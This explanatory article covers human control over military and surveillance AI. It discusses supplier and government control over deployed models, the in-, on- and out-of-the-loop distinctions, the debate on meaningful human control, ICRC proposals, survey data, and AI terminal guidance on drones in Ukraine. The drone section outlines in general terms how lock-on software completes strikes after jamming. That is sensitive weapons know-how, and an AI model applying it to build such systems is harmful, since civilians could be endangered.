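# Human control and deployment decisions in military and surveillance uses of AI

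## Who decides how a military or surveillance AI is used

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence in weapons, in software that helps staff choose targets, and in cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, gives a similar list. Police forces and interior ministries use some of the same technology to identify and follow people, and political operatives use it to write propaganda. Most of the public argument is about human control, and diplomats have spent more than ten years discussing how much of it autonomous weapons require. In March 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, sued the US government after a dispute over whether a supplier may set conditions on how the military uses its model.

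Older military software usually did one job, but a general-purpose model can do many. Anthropic says US national security agencies use its AI model, Claude, for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. An analyst could use such a model to summarise intercepted messages, and a colleague could use the same model to rank the senders for arrest. An outsider who studies only the model will therefore learn fairly little about its effects, which depend on the people who handle it between its development and its use in war or surveillance.

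### From the developer to the operator

The developer's staff train the model. They see the training data and test results, and they can change almost anything about how the model behaves or decline to build a version for a given purpose. The model hasn't been deployed at this stage, so they can't see how it is used in practice.

The supplier sells access, signs the contract and writes the usage policy, which states what customers may not do. Anthropic both develops and supplies Claude, while some other deals go through a cloud company or a defence contractor. How much a supplier can see after the sale depends largely on where the model runs. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into Claude, and no "kill switch", once the US Department of Defense (which also calls itself the Department of War) has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).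 Its rival OpenAI, by contrast, says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI operates and updates, and that OpenAI employees with security clearances work alongside the customer.

Both companies had reasons to describe things as they did. Anthropic was rebutting the charge that it posed a risk to the military's supply chain, so it benefited from appearing unable to interfere. OpenAI was defending a deal it made after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. Still, the technical difference is real, because a supplier can watch the traffic and turn down requests when it runs the model itself, but mostly can't when the model runs inside the customer's closed network.

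President Trump has since limited suppliers' control over military AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, orders agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Read strictly, the order seems to cover a safety filter that the supplier updates on its own and that can refuse a soldier's request, so it is unclear how OpenAI's arrangement fits with it.

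The deploying agency chooses the system's purpose and probably has the most power of anyone in the chain. Its officials decide which data go in, whether the system connects to a weapon or a police database, who gets an account and how many people check the results. They can see the logs, and they can test the model before deployment and reject it. They can also use it for a new purpose later without asking an engineer to build anything.

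A military commander, or a supervisor in a police force or intelligence service, decides the area and duration of a particular operation, the rules for opening fire, and the pace at which staff must work. Commanders see intelligence and performance reports but rarely see how the model works. They can refuse to use a tool for a mission, and they are formally responsible. US targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area whatever automated tool they use, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026.

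The designers decide what the operator at the end of the chain sees on screen, which may include a name, a location, a confidence score and some of the evidence. The operator can approve or reject the candidate, or ask for more information, in the time the commander allows, but can't change the criteria the software used to pick candidates and won't see the ones it left out. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive covers weapon systems and no others, so software that only recommends a target can fall outside it.

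The operator, then, knows most about the individual case and can change the least about the system. The developer is in the reverse position.

### Whether a human controls the system, and which human

People often fail to separate the question of whether any human controls the system from the question of which humans control it and who can hold them accountable.

In a hypothetical case, an interior ministry installs cameras in a railway station that match faces against a watchlist. The minister has put forty journalists on the list, which is secret and which no judge or member of parliament has seen. A trained officer, who answers only to the minister, checks every match. The officer has plenty of time, sees the original photographs and rejects about a third of the alerts, and police stop nobody without the officer's approval. By any reasonable standard a human controls this system, but a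 better screen, more training and a slower pace would make it more accurate at finding the journalists.

The opposite failure is also possible, in which the public knows exactly whom to blame but nobody controls the individual shot. For example, a parliament could vote in open session for an automatic gun that defends a naval base against missiles, publish the rules for its use and hold an inquiry after each firing, even though the gun reacts too fast for any sailor to stop it.

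Official documents tend to address control of the AI system itself and leave the rest to the officials in charge. Trump's memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. It holds commanders, directors and heads of agencies accountable for ensuring that the use of AI respects civil liberties and the law. The minister in the hypothetical case could accept both provisions without changing the list.

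### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Specialists distinguish three arrangements by the human's role in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

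The US military uses other terms for much the same scale. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* (mid-2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The term "supervised" can mislead newcomers, because the supervisor may step in but the weapon can attack without anyone doing so. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the official US definition of an autonomous weapon system, one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated, expressly includes weapons with a supervisor.

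Autonomous weapons are not new, and some are simple. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and its more complex examples include the radar-guided guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. The ICRC adds that militaries generally use today's systems against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that a human operator supervises almost all of these systems in real time.

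The same machine can also move between these arrangements. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) gives the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the operator fires at the target that the system has detected and selected, and in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can carry out an entire attack alone, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target. The arrangement depends on the machine's setting and the standing orders, both of which a commander can change, so it can't be determined by taking one of these drones apart.

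According to a report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. The report said the new text describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was speaking about the present and the doctrine is about the future.

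### Weapons that act and software that advises

A decision-support system recommends a target, a person or an action and leaves the decision to a human. Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compare it with an autonomous weapon by dividing an attack into four phases: setting the aims, finding targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the damage. An autonomous weapon works only in the mission phase, applying a general decision people made beforehand, such as "radars of this type, in this area", to whatever its sensors detect. Decision-support software can be used in every phase, though Blanchard and Bruun think its use in setting the aims is still more hope than practice.

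An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will attack the bus unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person accepts it. Decision support is much safer when that person has the time, evidence and authority to disagree. But the software has already sorted and filtered what the person sees, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even a system that requires human approval for every strike can therefore leave the person approving whatever it recommends.

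### What the law of war asks of the people involved

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. Three of its duties come up repeatedly.

- Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A civilian van that the enemy has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front may be a target during that use and ordinarily stops being one afterwards.
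- Proportionality: do not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof.
- Precautions in attack: do everything feasible to verify the target, to keep civilian harm low and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A crew that sees a school bus pull up beside an ammunition truck holds its fire, if it still can.

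These duties bind human beings. According to the ICRC, a machine may carry out technical tasks, but commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. Autonomous weapons make this harder because the user doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that, before switching the weapon on, the user has to assess every strike that could reasonably follow across the whole area and period of its operation. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) considers a weapon whose functioning can change after activation through machine learning potentially indiscriminate by nature if users can't understand, predict or explain what it will do. That would make it illegal everywhere.

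Governments disagree about whether international humanitarian law (IHL) already requires human control. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that it does, while the United States regards human control and judgement as useful ways to comply with the law, not as legal requirements in themselves. IHL also applies only in armed conflict, so it would not protect the journalists in the railway station, who would have to rely on human rights law and their own country's statutes.

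### The instruments, and who holds them

Six kinds of instrument can restrain the people in the chain, and they differ a good deal in who can use them.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | Member states, mostly by diplomatic pressure; courts where they have jurisdiction | The member states |
| Domestic statute | Prosecutors, regulators and courts | The legislature |
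| Military directive | The military's own chain of command | The defence ministry, or the head of government above it |
| Procurement contract | Either party, by suing or by ending the contract | Both parties together |
| Usage policy | The supplier, if it can detect a breach | The supplier, unless a contract prevents it |
| Court review | Judges, once someone with the right to sue brings a case | A higher court, or the legislature by amending the law |

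Treaties have the widest reach but take the longest to agree. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block a result. States that lose patience can go to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or negotiate outside the UN, as Bruun and colleagues note that states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The states that object most could then stay out.

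A directive is far quicker to change than a law because it does not need a vote of Congress. The Pentagon wrote and enforces Directive 3000.09, and in June 2026 Trump's memorandum gave the department 90 days to update it.

Contracts can change even faster. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February 2026 and published extra language against the domestic surveillance of Americans on 2 March. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because the department writes its own policy, it could weaken this restriction if later policy changes applied to the contract. OpenAI says they don't, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published clause gives a date for Directive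 3000.09 but not for department policy in general.

OpenAI can end the contract if the customer breaks the terms, but the government can also end contracts with suppliers it finds troublesome. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A usage policy gives the supplier even less control than a contract. Anthropic told the appeals court that it would have no way of seeing a breach inside a classified network.

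Courts can overrule an agency, but only when somebody brings a case. The memorandum contains the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable in court, so anyone who sues must rely on some other law. Anthropic did so, and by April 2026 it had won in a federal court in San Francisco, while the appeals court in Washington had declined to block the Pentagon's actions during a parallel case, Newsday (2026) reported. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could pay for lawyers, but someone whom an analyst has added to a secret watchlist will usually not know that there is anything to challenge.

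## The demand for meaningful human control over weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have asked for more than a person in the loop, because an operator can approve every strike and still control very little. They want meaningful human control, roughly meaning that people understand, direct and answer for each use of force. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, find broad agreement on this ideal but much disagreement about how to put it into practice.

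### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law. On 23 April 2013 it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). The same day it published a critique of British policy, *Killer Robots* (2013).

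A British defence minister had just told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking anyone, as a small technical step. The note called this entirely legal, provided somebody could show that the controlling system had assessed the rules of war properly. A promise of human control alone rules out almost nothing because, as Article 36 observed, a human would set some parameters of any mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 considered that clearly not enough.

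Article 36 asked for three things in each individual attack. The people planning it need information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, the aim of the mission and the likely effects. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon moves through a series of attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

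The demand for meaningful human control was meant to exclude weapons that no human controls, and also weapons whose operator is formally in the loop but contributes nothing to the decision to fire. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and has no other information.

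Critics complained early on that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 (2016) replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments define the control they require, and that it had always offered the phrase as a way to structure a debate. In *Evaluating human control*, Article 36 calls the phrase a placeholder. This fairly answers the complaint about wording, but it also implies that the phrase can't settle a hard case by itself.

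People also disagree about what the human should control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that many speakers drop the words "over individual attacks" and may then mean control over the weapon or its critical functions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) uses the phrase for control over selecting and engaging targets. An admiral who sends out armed robot boats for a week and can recall them at any time controls the weapons in one sense, but may know nothing about any particular attack.

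### Who answers for a machine's war crime

The philosophical argument behind this demand predates the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that we would call a war crime if a soldier did it. He considered several candidates and rejected each of them.

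The programmers built a machine to make choices, so it seems unfair to blame them for a choice they could neither predict nor control. The commanding officer ordered the machine into battle, but the order didn't determine whom it would attack. The machine chose, in some sense, but it can't suffer, so nobody can really punish it. Sparrow then adds the moral premise that a war is just only if somebody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Since nobody can justly bear responsibility for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes, Sparrow concludes that it would be unethical to use such weapons. Other writers call this lack of anyone to hold responsible the responsibility gap.

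In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies that the military chain of command already solves the problem because it spreads responsibility over many people. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues go further and argue that there is no responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to the deployment.

These replies show that an army can always find someone who contributed to the death, but they don't fully answer Sparrow's point, which was about fairness. A captain might use a well-tested weapon exactly as the manual prescribes, and it might attack an ambulance for reasons that no engineer can reconstruct afterwards. A court-martial could convict the captain, and the army could even announce beforehand that it will always hold captains responsible, but it's hard to see what this captain did wrong.

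Sparrow's argument also has a weakness. When a faulty fin sends an ordinary missile off course and it kills a family, people call it an accident and look for negligence, but they don't conclude that missiles are unethical. To reach a stronger conclusion about autonomous weapons, Sparrow needs the machine to be enough of an agent that its choice isn't just a malfunction, but not so much of one that it can be blamed. A munition that dives on a certain kind of radar signal is far from being that kind of agent. The responsibility gap therefore looks narrow for simple weapons, and it widens as the weapon's behaviour gets harder for its users to foresee.

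### Dignity and prediction

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School, has a different objection, which would hold even if blame were easy to assign. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Asaro argues that individuals and states have a duty not to delegate to a machine the power to initiate lethal force. He holds that a human must determine that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case", and he wanted a treaty to establish this before such weapons spread. Kahn (2022) calls this view Prohibitionism and quotes Asaro's appeal to human dignity, which says we cannot accept "an automated system making the decision to take a human life".

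The dignity argument doesn't depend on error rates, so better engineering wouldn't resolve it. On this view, using a machine that never hit a civilian would still be wrong, because nobody considered whether the particular person it killed should die. But the argument doesn't easily distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons, because a gunner who shells a map square hasn't considered the people in it either.

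Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) reviews this literature and concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other ways of waging war do too. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) similarly accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is better than critics had admitted, but argues that such targeting still fails to respect the enemy's humanity. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory.

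The ICRC has used the dignity argument too. Its 2018 ethics report held that how people decide to kill matters, not only who dies. But the ICRC relies at least as much on an argument about predictability. The law requires users to limit a weapon's effects, which they can't do unless they can anticipate them. Someone who finds talk of dignity empty can still accept this argument, and it gives engineers and lawyers something to test.

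### Tracking and tracing

The most careful account of what control consists of is a 2018 paper by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology. As Liu and Xu explain, the paper starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons. A driver's habit of checking the mirror before changing lanes is such a mechanism, unlike a seizure.

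Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system that includes machines.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person in the design or use of the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others can fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

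A hypothetical case shows how the conditions work. A commander releases a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds something to attack, over a five-by-eight-kilometre rectangle of farmland. For two hours it will dive on any mobile air-defence radar whose signal matches one in its library. The enemy is jamming the radio, so nobody can call the drone back. Reconnaissance half an hour before launch found two such radars in the rectangle and no civilians.

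The commander wants to destroy the radars because they threaten friendly aircraft, but would hold fire if an attack would kill many civilians. The munition responds only to the radar signal. Suppose after eighty minutes one crew parks its radar beside a school where displaced families have just taken shelter. Tracking has failed if the munition still dives, because the commander now has an excellent reason not to attack.

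A shorter flight would have helped a good deal. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 80 kilometres in two hours but less than seven in ten minutes, so during the two-hour flight the families could have come from far outside the area the reconnaissance team checked. A ten-minute flight over the same fields might satisfy tracking with the same munition, because situations in which it would fail to respond to the commander's reasons would rarely arise. Article 36 likewise argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer duration mean less control, although a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

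Tracing can hold even where tracking fails. The munition would still hit the school if the commander had trained with it, knew that its library sometimes misidentifies a civilian weather radar as a military one, and accepted responsibility for the launch. But there would then be a person who understood the weapon and could answer for it in court.

In a variation of this case, the supplier replaced the signal library the night before and told nobody in the unit. The engineer understands the new library but doesn't know where the munition is flying, while the commander knows where it is flying but not what it will attack. Neither meets the tracing condition, even if the munition happens to hit only radars.

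The theory is useful because it separates these failures, which call for different remedies. A shorter flight or a working radio link improves tracking, while training and a ban on unannounced updates improve tracing. But every weapon doesn't respond to some reasons once a soldier has fired it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how many such reasons there can be before control stops being meaningful.

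### Older weapons, better machines and existing law

Soldiers have often had very little control over where their weapons land, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, noted in a 2015 primer. Bomber crews in the Second World War dropped unguided bombs that mostly missed, and artillery crews fire at targets they can't see. A definition of meaningful human control that requires more control than those crews had would rule out many weapons that nobody is trying to ban.

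Horowitz and Scharre proposed a more modest standard. Under it, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must be properly designed and tested, and the operators properly trained. The two-hour munition could meet this standard, since operators may make the informed decision at launch.

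The comparison with older weapons rightly corrects the idea that soldiers used to see each enemy they attacked, but it proves less than it seems to. Shells that miss mostly land near the aiming point, within a minute or so of firing. The munition over the farmland can strike anywhere in 40 square kilometres at any time in two hours, and what it strikes depends on what turns up. Wartime bombing does not show that so little control was acceptable either, since governments agreed after the war to prohibit bombardment that treats several separate military targets in a city as one.

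Article 36 had anticipated part of this objection. It acknowledged in 2013 that ships' anti-missile guns, and some munitions that use sensors to find armoured vehicles, already select the final target themselves. The argument for their legality is that the operator understands the sensor and decides where and for how long it will work. Article 36 didn't reject that argument, but complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight the limits on area and time should be.

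The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot doesn't need to protect its own life, so it can wait for more certainty before firing. It doesn't panic or take revenge for a dead friend, and it may be able to combine information from more sensors than a soldier can. If so, requiring human decisions could lead to more civilian deaths, and people who oppose autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity have to say how many deaths they would accept to uphold that principle.

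*Crimes of Dispassion*, an essay on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, answers that such arguments too often rest on an idealised picture. It also argues that handing violence to technology weakens the moral restraint of the people who order it, because killing becomes routine. This has some merit, since soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders and a machine would have to be built to do so. But machine perception has improved enormously since Arkin first made the case, so the objection that machines can't tell a soldier from a farmer is weaker than it was. The relevant comparison is between real units with and without the weapon, in the same kind of fighting. Armed forces hold most of the data needed for this and rarely publish it.

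Some governments think the demand is unnecessary. In 2013 the British foreign office minister Alistair Burt told parliament that existing IHL was sufficient to regulate these weapons. On this view, the law already forbids any attack that fails the tests of distinction and proportionality, however the weapon works, so a new rule would either repeat the law or forbid something lawful. The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" gives commanders more discretion than Article 36 would.

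Article 36 has a good answer to this. The law applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people, who must judge each attack in the circumstances of the time. It doesn't limit how large an attack can be. If commanders come to treat a two-week hunt for every radar in a province as one attack, they can make a single legal judgement at the start and formally comply with every rule. National reviews of new weapons wouldn't catch the change, because the reviewers would be using the same broad definition of an attack. Someone could accept this argument and still prefer a narrower remedy than a general requirement of human control, such as a legal limit on how much time and territory one attack may cover.

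### Command instead of control

Control might also be the wrong thing to ask for. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), by Hepworth, Assaad and two other researchers working in Australia, proposes replacing it with a relationship modelled on "mission command", which Western armies already use. A commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve that purpose. The paper proposes treating capable machines in much the same way.

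Hepworth and colleagues' case against control is mainly practical. Continuous supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. It also slows the machine to the speed of its supervisor, and it seems paradoxical to buy an autonomous system and then restrict its autonomy. These are real problems, and any rule that requires live intervention would be most restrictive in jammed areas, where armies have the strongest reasons to want autonomy. But Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight of a system's actions with the power to step in. That is stricter than the position of Article 36, which says only that some capacity to intervene may be necessary when a weapon operates for a longer period.

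A fictional medical evacuation illustrates the proposal. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle, picks the second of three routes, and orders the vehicle to check back if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour on its own. The commander approves it a little later, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

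The vehicle broke its limit for a good reason, and the commander could resolve the breach by approving it afterwards. But if a munition leaves its rectangle to follow a radar into a town and attacks there, later approval can't undo the harm to the people in the town. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines. An officer can delegate to a lieutenant partly because they share a training and a culture, and because the lieutenant can be imprisoned for wrongdoing.

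Command and control may differ less than their names suggest. A machine that stays within its commander's intent, including the parts about civilians, satisfies the tracking condition. The proposal still needs rules about which limits a weapon may never exceed without permission, and for lethal force those rules would closely resemble what advocates of control want.

### What the ICRC would prohibit and what it would restrict

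The ICRC has tried to turn the demand into rules that don't depend on the word "meaningful". Since 2021 it has proposed that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict all the others. The latest version of this proposal is its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026).

One prohibition covers weapons whose effects the users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. The other covers weapons that people trigger by being present, coming near them or touching them, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons wouldn't create a serious risk of unlawful killing. It worries about civilians and about soldiers whom the law protects because they are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. It adds that police forces might adopt the weapons and armed groups might acquire or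 modify them.

For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. An autonomous weapon launched during that journey could reach the bus after it has gone back to carrying civilians, whereas a tank would still be a military object. The 2021 proposal also called for limits on the duration, area and scale of use, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and human supervision with the ability to switch the weapon off in time.

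Under this scheme, the munition over the farmland has an acceptable target, because a military radar is a military objective by nature. It would probably violate the limits on duration and supervision, since nobody can recall it for two hours. A version that attacked anyone carrying a rifle would be illegal everywhere, even on an island with only enemy troops on it.

The ICRC would permit a munition that destroys a tank, even though this usually kills the crew, because its rule depends on what triggers the weapon rather than on who dies. This is rather odd if the rule is meant to protect dignity, since no human considered the tank crew individually either. But the rule makes good sense if the aim is to make the weapon's effects predictable, because a sensor is much less likely to mistake a tractor for a tank than a farmer for a fighter.

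Arkin's argument is also strongest against the ban on anti-personnel weapons. The ICRC's reasons in the August paper are mostly about risk, so a machine that reliably recognised surrender would weaken them. Such weapons could still spread to police forces and armed groups, and that danger may be the better reason for a ban. The draft that diplomats were considering that month included neither the anti-personnel ban nor the restriction to military objects.

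### What the public accepts

Campaigners have often claimed public support for a ban. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how far people's unease extends. For the study, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 in each of nine countries and quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from reading satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also said how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

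| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
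| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system had the lowest average rating of the six uses in every country, but that average fell below the midpoint only in Britain. Yet people agreed strongly that machines should never decide on life and death alone. The wording may partly explain this mismatch, because the item described a defensive system that attacks enemy units on a battlefield. Jungherr and colleagues think that ratings of an offensive weapon would probably have matched people's principled objections more closely. People may also endorse a principle more firmly in the abstract than when they picture an attacking army.

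General opinions about AI predicted the answers far better than moral objections did. For each extra point respondents gave AI's benefits to society on a seven-point scale, their combined support for the six uses rose by 0.45 points, with other attitudes and demographics held constant. An extra point on a hawkishness scale went with a rise of 0.17. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to the combined score (−0.01), although it clearly lowered support for the autonomous system. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. The researchers suggest that some respondents fear falling behind a rival, but a single survey can't establish that.

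The averages in the table probably overstate support somewhat, because they leave out people who gave no rating, and people with stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give none. The share of respondents who said they were unable to assess any of the six items ranged from 6.6 per cent in China to 28.5 per cent in France. No item described a person who has the fire button and approves each strike without the time or information to judge it, so the survey can't show whether the public would count that as human control.

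## Drones that find and strike targets in Ukraine

Both armies in the war in Ukraine rely on cheap attack drones that a pilot usually steers using live video. The video and steering commands travel by radio, so an enemy who jams the signal can make the drone miss. Jamming is probably the main reason both armies have given their drones more autonomy.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses. Armies put jammers close to whatever they want to protect, and hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends, so the drone tends to lose its link to the operator just before impact. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, describes this as a frequent problem in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a summary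 of a Business Insider article. Even without jamming, a steep dive can break the connection between an operator and the Hornet, an attack drone from Perennial Autonomy that uses a Starlink satellite terminal.

One remedy for jamming is to steer the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. But Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that the cable's weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry and how long it can fly. Another remedy is to program the drone with coordinates, but this is little use against a moving truck. The remaining option is to put a camera and a small computer on board and let the drone finish the attack alone.

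### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. Soldiers also call it "target lock", and the Ukrainian version that fixes on one part of a target is "pixel lock", as Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* explains. A typical attack goes like this:

1. The operator flies the drone towards the enemy and finds a target in the video, such as a truck.
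2. The operator marks the truck on the screen. The software stores what that patch of the picture looks like and looks for the closest match in each new frame.
3. Jamming cuts the link, so the operator loses the picture and can no longer steer.
4. The software keeps correcting the drone's course towards the truck until the drone hits it.

According to Bondar, the basic version of the tracking software on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone with a foam and plywood airframe, follows whatever moving, high-contrast object the operator has locked onto and doesn't classify it. It would also follow an ambulance, so the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians rests entirely on the operator.

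The operator at least chooses the target shortly before the strike. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, puts the average range for recognising a target at about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 36 to 72 seconds. Nobody can call off the attack if a child runs up to the target in that time, but there is little time for the situation to change. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected the target.

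### What the armies have fielded

Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, and Russian developers announced serial production of the jam-resistant Tyuvik in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a small number compared with the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance, which would have been about a million drones.

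Bondar cites reports that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated loitering munition. The Molniya started at about $300, while estimates for the Lancet are commonly around $50,000. All the Molniya variants in mass production now come with basic AI functions.

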